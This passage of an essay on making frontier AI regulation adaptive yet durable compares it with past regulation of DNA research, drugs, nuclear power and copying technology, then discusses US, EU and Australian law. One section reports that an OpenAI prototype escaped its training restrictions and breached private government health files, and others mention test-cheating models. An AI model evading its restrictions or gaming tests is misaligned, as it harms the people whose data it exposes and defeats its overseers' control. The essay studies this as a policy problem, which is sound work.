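In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Nobody knew whether this could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes an early dispute. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called him to object, partly because the bacteria that might end up with this DNA live in the human gut. Researchers at the time handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths.

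In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued even stricter guidelines in June 1976. The highest level of containment required airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

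The experiments caused no known harm. By 1978, the original rules had proved unnecessarily restrictive, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982). In a later memoir, Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar restrictions had also made it harder to find out what the risks were. The NIH did not propose a formal programme to assess them until April 1979, almost three years after it issued the guidelines.

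The 1976 guidelines had no procedure for revision. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who wrote the memoir's foreword, thinks this may have been a bigger problem than their strictness, because any proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. The December 1978 version added a revision procedure. The NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted most experiments with the laboratory strain of bacteria that about 80 percent of studies used. Some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

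No new epidemic pathogen emerged by accident in three decades of this research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Walters, who served on the committee, estimates that the episode delayed the science by two or three years at most, but nobody has measured the delay.

Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines partly because they were easier to revise than a law. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, and none passed. Revising the guidelines was easy, though, because almost all the evidence favoured looser rules, which most researchers already wanted. The NIH never had to impose much stricter rules on an industry that had grown up under lenient ones, so the case is weak evidence on whether a regulator could do that to AI developers. It is also impossible to tell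 whether the guidelines prevented any accidents or whether none would have happened without them.

### Accelerated drug approval

A drug that shrinks tumours may not help patients live longer, and finding out can take years. In 1992 the FDA, under pressure from patients, began to approve some drugs for serious diseases before their benefit was confirmed. Under this process, called accelerated approval, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

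The confirmatory evidence has often come late. The US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 (HHS OIG, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

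Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, reports that Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues found 54 percent of 177 trials had missed their due dates. The inspector general's figure is lower partly because it leaves out trials that had finished late.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced 166 approved uses of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61 percent to regular approval, 18 percent had been withdrawn, and 20 percent were still waiting. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. Drugs that showed a high benefit in the confirmatory trial converted sooner, so a long delay is a warning that a drug may have less benefit.

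Regular approval does not always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer indications with at least five years of follow-up. Of these, 22 percent had been withdrawn and 15 percent still had trials under way, which leaves about 63 percent with regular approval. But OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports that only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The FDA has often accepted a second surrogate measurement to confirm the first. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by using one benchmark to confirm another when neither predicts what happens outside the test.

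Regulators can also be slow to act on bad news. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* reports that a review of 24 approvals found three drugs, including Makena, that the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Another was Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that initially cost $56,000 a year, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026).

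Congress changed the rules in December 2022, thirty years after the programme began. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval or within a set time after it, and companies must report progress every six months. Tibau and colleagues' figures support requiring trials to start early, since drugs whose trials were already running converted in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The reform may save less time than this difference suggests, because companies may start trials earlier for drugs they expect to succeed. In January 2026, Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* still found 24 overdue requirements, seven of them more than a year late, though the oldest had fallen due before the reform.

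Early access to cancer drugs has nevertheless extended lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, at an additional cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals produced 68 percent of the gain. Fewer than half the patients received a drug that had been shown to lengthen life, and 17 percent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) was more positive, finding better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs it studied. It also suggested using evidence beyond randomised trials to confirm benefits in rarer conditions. Some of that work came from Genentech, a drug company with an interest in the findings.

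### Nuclear power

When American utilities began ordering large reactors in the 1960s, nobody had enough operating experience to estimate how often one would melt down, so the Atomic Energy Commission relied on fixed safety rules. Its engineers listed severe accidents, such as a complete break in the largest cooling pipe, and a designer had to show that the plant could withstand each one even if a piece of safety equipment failed. The commission assumed that a plant built this way could also handle lesser accidents.

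The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged that assumption in 1975. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of each chain of failures that could lead to a meltdown. Suppose a plant has a leak once in 100 years of operation, and its main and backup pumps each fail to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a leak leads to a meltdown once in a million years. If both pumps also depend on one electrical supply that fails one time in 500, a leak leads to a meltdown about once in 48,000 years. Plants with either design would meet a rule that only required two pumps, despite the difference in risk.

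Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that the rules emphasised. Critics objected that the study understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the new safety regulator, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, an accident close to the kind Rasmussen's team had warned about happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

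The commission ordered changes to equipment and training soon afterwards, but it adopted risk assessment more slowly. In 1988 it asked every plant to search for its own weaknesses, and in 1995 it decided to use risk assessment throughout its work wherever the methods and data were good enough. It had taken 20 years and a serious accident for the method to become general policy, and the fixed rules stayed in force alongside it.

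No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. Risk assessment doesn't fully explain this, because operators also improved their training and began to share reports of faults. The method also has limits. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. A calculation that treated those two failures as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of the accident. The AI safety case for a town's water supply had the same weakness.

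### The Audio Home Recording Act

Record companies feared digital tape recorders because, unlike ordinary cassette recorders, they could make copies of copies with no loss of quality. In 1992, when nobody knew which machines people would use to copy music, Congress required digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original recording but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers and importers had to pay a royalty of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank discs and tapes. In return, the law protected consumers from copyright lawsuits over private, non-commercial copying.

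Few consumers bought digital tape recorders. By the late 1990s people were copying CDs onto computers and exchanging the files online. The Act covered devices whose main purpose was to record music, so it left out general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act also didn't cover the Rio, an early portable music player, partly because the Rio took its music from a computer's hard drive.

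Congress had planned for some change by letting the secretary of commerce approve new systems for blocking copies and letting officials raise the maximum royalty on each device. But no official could change the definition of a recorder, and Congress did not update it to cover computers. Record companies turned to other copyright law to sue the file-sharing service Napster.

People had owned personal computers for more than a decade in 1992, and the Act's drafters chose to leave them out. The failure to predict technology that Winter and Bullock describe is therefore only part of why the Act failed. As with the $100 million test in SB 1047, limiting the law's scope made it easier to accept but also easier for technology to outgrow. The consequences were modest because the harm was lost music sales.

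### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

None of the four cases tests whether a fixed review or expiry date leads to real revision. Bennear and Wiener found that agencies review rules more often when a statute requires it, but an agency can complete a review without changing the rule. In American surveillance law, a single expiry clause has had quite different effects at different times.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave investigators new powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date for section 215, which let the government obtain business records, and then extended the section several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. When the section next expired,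 in June 2015, Congress restored it but banned the bulk collection. In March 2020 it lapsed again because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal.

Congress thus renewed the same section routinely, reformed it substantially, and let it lapse because of deadlock. It made its biggest change after a leak, rather than any process the law provided for, revealed to the public how the government was using the power.

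A planned study may not answer the question either. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 had a ten-year limit, and Congress ordered an early study of its effects. When the ban expired in 2004, researchers still could not say with confidence how much it had reduced gun violence. Legislators who set a date for revising an AI law should therefore ask whether the necessary study could produce a clear answer by then.

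### Which conditions carry over to AI

Biologists could study recombinant DNA fairly safely because they could keep most experiments inside a laboratory and use weakened bacteria that struggled to survive outside it. AI researchers can isolate a model too, but the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation can fail, and a model is no longer isolated once its developer publishes the weights. Biologists also faced much the same question from year to year, so each year without an accident added to the evidence, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models.

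The NIH also had a simple means of enforcement, because it paid for much of the research. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980, the NIH penalised him through his grants. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, so a regulator would need legal penalties instead.

Drug regulators can combine the records of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this is harder with AI, since a report about one version of a model may not apply to a modified one. They also note that an unapproved drug on a shelf endangers almost nobody, while someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

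Provisional approval is also easier to justify for drugs because a mistake harms only the patients who take the drug, most of whom are already seriously ill. Over many approvals, a few great successes can outweigh the failures. With catastrophic AI risk, the harm from one wrong approval could outweigh the benefits of all the right ones. Provisional release is therefore safer when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, limits who can use it and can shut it off quickly.

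Reactors run for decades, so a three-year risk study still describes a working plant when it is finished, whereas a three-year study of a frontier model would probably describe a model its developer had already replaced. Nuclear regulators can also learn from minor faults before one causes a major accident, and AI regulators could do the same if developers reported near misses in enough detail. For extreme outcomes that nobody has yet seen, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* suggests planning around imagined scenarios. The *Reactor Safety Study* partly did this, but regulators were slow to use its findings.

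AI has one large advantage over all of these technologies because its tests are easy to repeat. An evaluator can reset a model and give it the same task hundreds of times, which a drug researcher can't do with a patient. The evaluator can then change one safeguard, rerun the tests overnight and see what difference it made. If the task takes place entirely on a computer, a confirmatory study might take days, so a regulator could require the results before release. Testing for dangers that depend on people doing physical work, such as making a biological weapon, would still require slow laboratory trials.

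Repeating an invalid test makes its result more precise but doesn't make the test valid. To help check validity, regulators could require developers to securely store the models they withdraw. Evaluators could then run each new test on these old models and check whether it would have predicted their known behaviour in public use. This could expose tests that fail to predict even common problems, but it wouldn't show how well a test predicts catastrophes, because none of those models would have caused one.

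A company that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it from every customer within hours. That speed helps only if someone decides to withdraw the model, and the long delays with drugs came mostly from waiting for trials and then for someone to act on the results. An AI law could avoid such delays by making a provisional release expire when its confirmatory study is due. A developer that finished late would lose sales until the results came in, so it would have a strong reason to start the study early.

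## Can rules made quickly also last?

A provisional release that expires gives a developer a reason to hurry its study only if the developer expects the law to still be in force at the deadline. People who say a law lasts may mean that its text stays the same, that its duties survive a change of government, or that it keeps serving its aim as the technology changes.

A measure can keep its text, survive changes of government or keep serving its aim without doing all three. The Audio Home Recording Act has remained law, largely unchanged, since 1992 under presidents of both parties, but it stopped serving its aim within a few years. The NIH kept rewriting its recombinant DNA guidelines, yet the duty to follow them survived the changes of president in 1977 and 1981. A law on catastrophic risk most needs to keep serving its aim, which requires it to survive elections but may be harder if its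 text never changes.

### Orders and promises

A US president can sign an executive order without waiting for Congress. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the most powerful models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to put the reporting on a regular schedule. As Winter and Bullock recount, companies would have reported the results of their internal safety evaluations and how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department eventually abandoned the rule.

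The rule failed even though its burden was light and the companies accepted its basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, and without the order there was little political support for finishing the rule.

Working faster might not have helped. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress and president can cancel rules that agencies completed in the last months of the previous Congress, and the Senate minority cannot block the vote. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law allows it. Any final version of a rule proposed in September 2024 would have fallen within that period, so rushing to finish it could have left the government with less power than abandoning it. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing may not last either, because his successor can revoke it in a day.

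Voluntary agreements can be even quicker because they need no legal basis. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and a company can leave it as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

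An accord can still prepare the way for a law. Once a company has hired an auditor and set up a committee, it has little more to do to comply with a statute that requires both. SB 53 similarly required safety frameworks that the leading developers were already publishing.

### Statutes that outlast their reasons

Repealing a statute usually takes as much agreement as passing one, so both its duties and its mistakes tend to survive elections. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call such laws "sticky" and think that statutes written for a particular technology are the worst kind. Companies reorganise around the law, and the people who earn a living from compliance come to support keeping it. A large state's law can also spread across the country, because manufacturers would rather make one product for all states than a different one for each.

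Their example is California's flammability rule for furniture, which became in effect a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms people understood only later. But the rule supports a broader conclusion than theirs, that agency rules can be as persistent as statutes when nobody has to revisit them. A state agency wrote the rule and could have changed it without a vote of the legislature, yet a test that exposed the filling to a small open flame stayed in force from 1975 until the agency replaced it in 2013.

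If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want them to include expiry dates, compulsory reviews and "sunrise" clauses. A sunrise clause delays a duty until a stated condition is met, such as the regulator having enough expertise to judge what companies send it. This would avoid requiring audits that nobody in government can understand. Making the condition depend on agreed testing methods would be risky, because evaluators may not settle on them for years and companies that dislike the duty could prolong the disagreement. A sunrise clause for frontier AI would need a deadline after which the duty starts even if the condition hasn't been met.

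Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians have the patience for adaptive statutes, and they would mostly rely on courts applying ordinary liability law. That approach suits defamation or a self-driving car crash better than a catastrophe whose damages the company could never pay.

The best argument for stable rules is that companies and evaluators invest only when they can predict what the law will require. Suppose an evaluation firm could build a laboratory for $30 million and earn $10 million from it in each of the next five years, as long as the law still required evaluations. If the requirement has a 95 percent chance of remaining in force each year, the laboratory would earn about $43 million on average. If the chance is 80 percent, it would earn about $27 million, less than it cost to build, so the firm would not build it. Europe's postponements have given companies a similar reason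 to delay spending.

The evaluation firm, though, mainly needs to predict whether developers will have to buy evaluations. It can change its methods every year and still recover most of its costs. Predictability is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a testing requirement in place than to fix the methods used.

### How much flexibility American courts allow

In the United States, a statute that leaves technical content to an agency has to withstand legal challenges. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress may let an agency make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test has been easy to pass, and the Supreme Court last struck down statutes for failing it in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a communications fund whose charges an agency resets every quarter. An instruction to set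 a compute threshold that covers the models most capable of causing mass casualties would probably pass too, although the three dissenting justices wanted a stricter test.

The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a general phrase in the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to license frontier models under the Defense Production Act would probably face the same objection.

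For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. If a law covered "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency applied it to a cheap but capable model like DeepSeek's V3, a judge could rule that Congress meant only the most expensive models. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. If the statute defined a frontier model as one that the agency designates after considering the model's abilities, the judge would mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within that authority and reasoned properly.

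The Supreme Court's recent decisions mostly limit what agencies can do with old or vague statutes, though Winter and Bullock describe them as limits on Congress's ability to delegate. Congress can still grant flexible powers in plain words, but it has to foresee which powers an agency will need. Agency rules have also become easier to challenge long after they are made. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Court held that the six-year period for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first injures the challenger, so an AI company founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2027.

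### Europe's layers

The European Union divides the work more explicitly. Under its treaties, legislators can let the European Commission amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law by delegated act. The AI Act therefore keeps the main duties on developers in the statute and lets the Commission change the computing threshold. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member governments object, and either can revoke it earlier.

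The code of practice is the most flexible layer. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, and no company has to sign it. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 but remained subject to the Act's duties. A company that withdraws from the White House accord is not subject to any such statute.

| Instrument | Time to put in place | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Days or weeks | Any company that signed it, for itself |
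| US executive order | Days or weeks | The next president |
| US agency rule | Usually a year or more | The agency through a new rule, Congress, or a court |
| US statute | Often years | Congress and the president, or a court |
| EU code of practice | About ten months for the first | Signatories, for themselves, or the Commission by revising it |
| EU delegated act | Months | The Commission through another act, or legislators by changing the law |
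| EU regulation | Three years for the AI Act | The Parliament and member governments, on a proposal from the Commission |

### The contest over state laws

A new federal statute can also remove existing duties by overriding the state laws that impose them, which is called preemption. A federal floor overrides only weaker state laws, while a ceiling also stops states from requiring more.

Opponents of state AI rules have tried several ways to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state laws. None of these measures was a statute,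 and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency alone can cancel a state law.

Political pressure can work without legal power. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

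In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replied that the draft would turn the current minimum requirements into the maximum.

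In exchange, the draft would have required large developers to undergo an audit every six months by a licensed auditor with full access to their records, staff and systems. It would also have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $300 million over three years. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the suspension unless Congress renewed them. Each developer might have faced about six audits before the duties lapsed. An evaluation firm deciding whether to build a laboratory would have had little assurance that the audits would continue, and states would have lost three years in which to improve their own rules. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists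 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a different version, but she has not released its full text. It would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does.

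If federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, state laws remain as a backup if a president declines to enforce the federal law or Congress lets it lapse. States could also keep trying different approaches. But someone has to decide which state laws count as more protective. Suppose the federal law requires a short incident report within 24 hours, and a state requires a detailed technical account within 30 days. Neither is clearly more protective, because the first is better for containing the incident and the second for learning from it. Congress could avoid many lawsuits by letting states add any duty that a company can obey alongside the federal one.

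Industry prefers a single standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small companies. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI. The complaint is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws share most of their wording and their main duties don't apply to the small companies Schruers worries about.

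The November elections strengthened supporters of a floor but did not give them control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans, and at least eleven to override a presidential veto. According to Politico, Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. A bill written by one party could pass the House but would need support from the other party to become law.

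Senate Republicans and Democrats have negotiated their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September article relaying a Reuters report, describes a plan that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some models, companies could challenge its decisions in court, and federal law would override state AI laws. The broad design duty would probably go out of date slowly, and support from both parties would make repeal less likely. But if the law also barred states from setting stricter rules, a weak interpretation by one federal agency would apply to the whole country.

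### Australia's promise to keep up

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a section of an Australian government health statistics portal that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

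On 10 November his government announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier companies operating in Australia. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
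- publish safety and security frameworks
- "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change".

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

The duty to respond to updated standards would let technical requirements change while the statute stays in place. How well this works will depend on who writes the updates and how long companies have to comply, which the announcement does not settle. Australian regulations generally cannot adopt future versions of an outside document unless their parent Act permits it, so Parliament would have to grant that power expressly. Either house can also reject most regulations soon after a minister or agency makes them, a check much like the one on delegated acts in Europe.

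The government announced its plan about two months after learning of the breach, but it published no draft bill, start date, penalty or definition of a frontier company. It has kept the full review of the incident secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the six duties would have prevented the breach. Rapid notification would have shortened the silence between June and September. Pre-release evaluation might not have helped, because the model was still in training.

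A parliamentary committee has since filled in some details, though none of its proposals is law yet. Its final report makes 46 recommendations, including a standing committee on AI and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), published on 2 December. Companies that train models abroad might meet the same requirements through other countries' safety institutes. In October the committee had also asked for continuing parliamentary scrutiny with rapid reviews of new regulation, as Xinhua reported in *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). People outside the regulator would then be responsible for noticing when a standard had gone out of date.

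### What to fix and what to leave open

A legislature that wants a law to be both quick and lasting can divide it between a statute and agency rules. The statute should set out the law's aim, the regulator's powers to inspect, test and stop a model, protection for whistleblowers, and funding that does not depend on a yearly vote. An agency can then choose the tests, decide how to score a model that cheats on them, and adjust the compute threshold within statutory limits.

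Duties to provide information belong mostly in the statute, because officials need incident reports whichever safety test turns out to be best. They also need the reporting requirements to stay fairly stable. If an agency changes the definition of an incident every year, nobody can tell whether a rise from 10 reports to 30 means more incidents or a wider definition. When the definition has to change, companies could report under both the old and new versions for a year.

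It is hard to tell where the technical part of a rule ends. An agency that raises the acceptable failure rate of a safeguard from 1 to 3 percent allows three times as many failures, even though the change looks technical. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice. The statute should therefore either set the acceptable level of risk or name an accountable official who must set it publicly. Technical experts should decide how to show that a model meets that level.

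This arrangement can be set up quickly. A legislature could first enact the agency's powers and the information duties, as the American states have largely done with information, and let the agency start with provisional tests. These tests will often be wrong, but the agency can replace them without the legislature having to amend the statute.

### When revision becomes weakening

Rules that are easy to revise favor whoever takes part most in revising them. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, can happen without bribery. Developers have the staff to answer every consultation and the data that officials need, and they may later hire those officials. Members of the public each have little at stake in any one amendment, so few respond.

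Revisions that each look small can add up to a large cut. If an agency reduces the number of required tests by a tenth in each of eight revisions, only 43 percent of the original number remains. A regulator should therefore compare every proposal with the original rule as well as with the latest version.

The same government that adopted a rule can also weaken it in a single step. In 2024 Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026 he signed a replacement based on notices to the public, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. The original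 law had not yet taken effect, so there was no evidence of how well it worked.

Loosening a rule is sometimes right, as when the NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines, so a law should allow loosening as well as tightening. Anyone judging a revision should ask whether the evidence has changed or only the pressure to revise the rule.

American courts can require an agency to justify reversing a rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained why it was abandoning airbags. This protection does not apply when a president revokes an order, Congress votes to change a law, or a company withdraws from an accord, which is a good reason to put technical requirements into agency rules once they are reasonably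 settled.

Under the Clean Water Act, when a factory renews its permit to discharge waste into a river, the new permit generally cannot be looser than the old one, though there are exceptions, including for new information. An AI law could similarly require an agency to publish new evidence before relaxing a safeguard, showing either that the danger was smaller or that another measure worked as well. A public institute such as AISI could review that evidence and publish any disagreement. The weak point would be the quality of the evidence, since a developer could support almost any relaxation with a test that a dangerous model would also pass. Before relying on a test, the institute should therefore check that it detects dangerous abilities deliberately planted in models.
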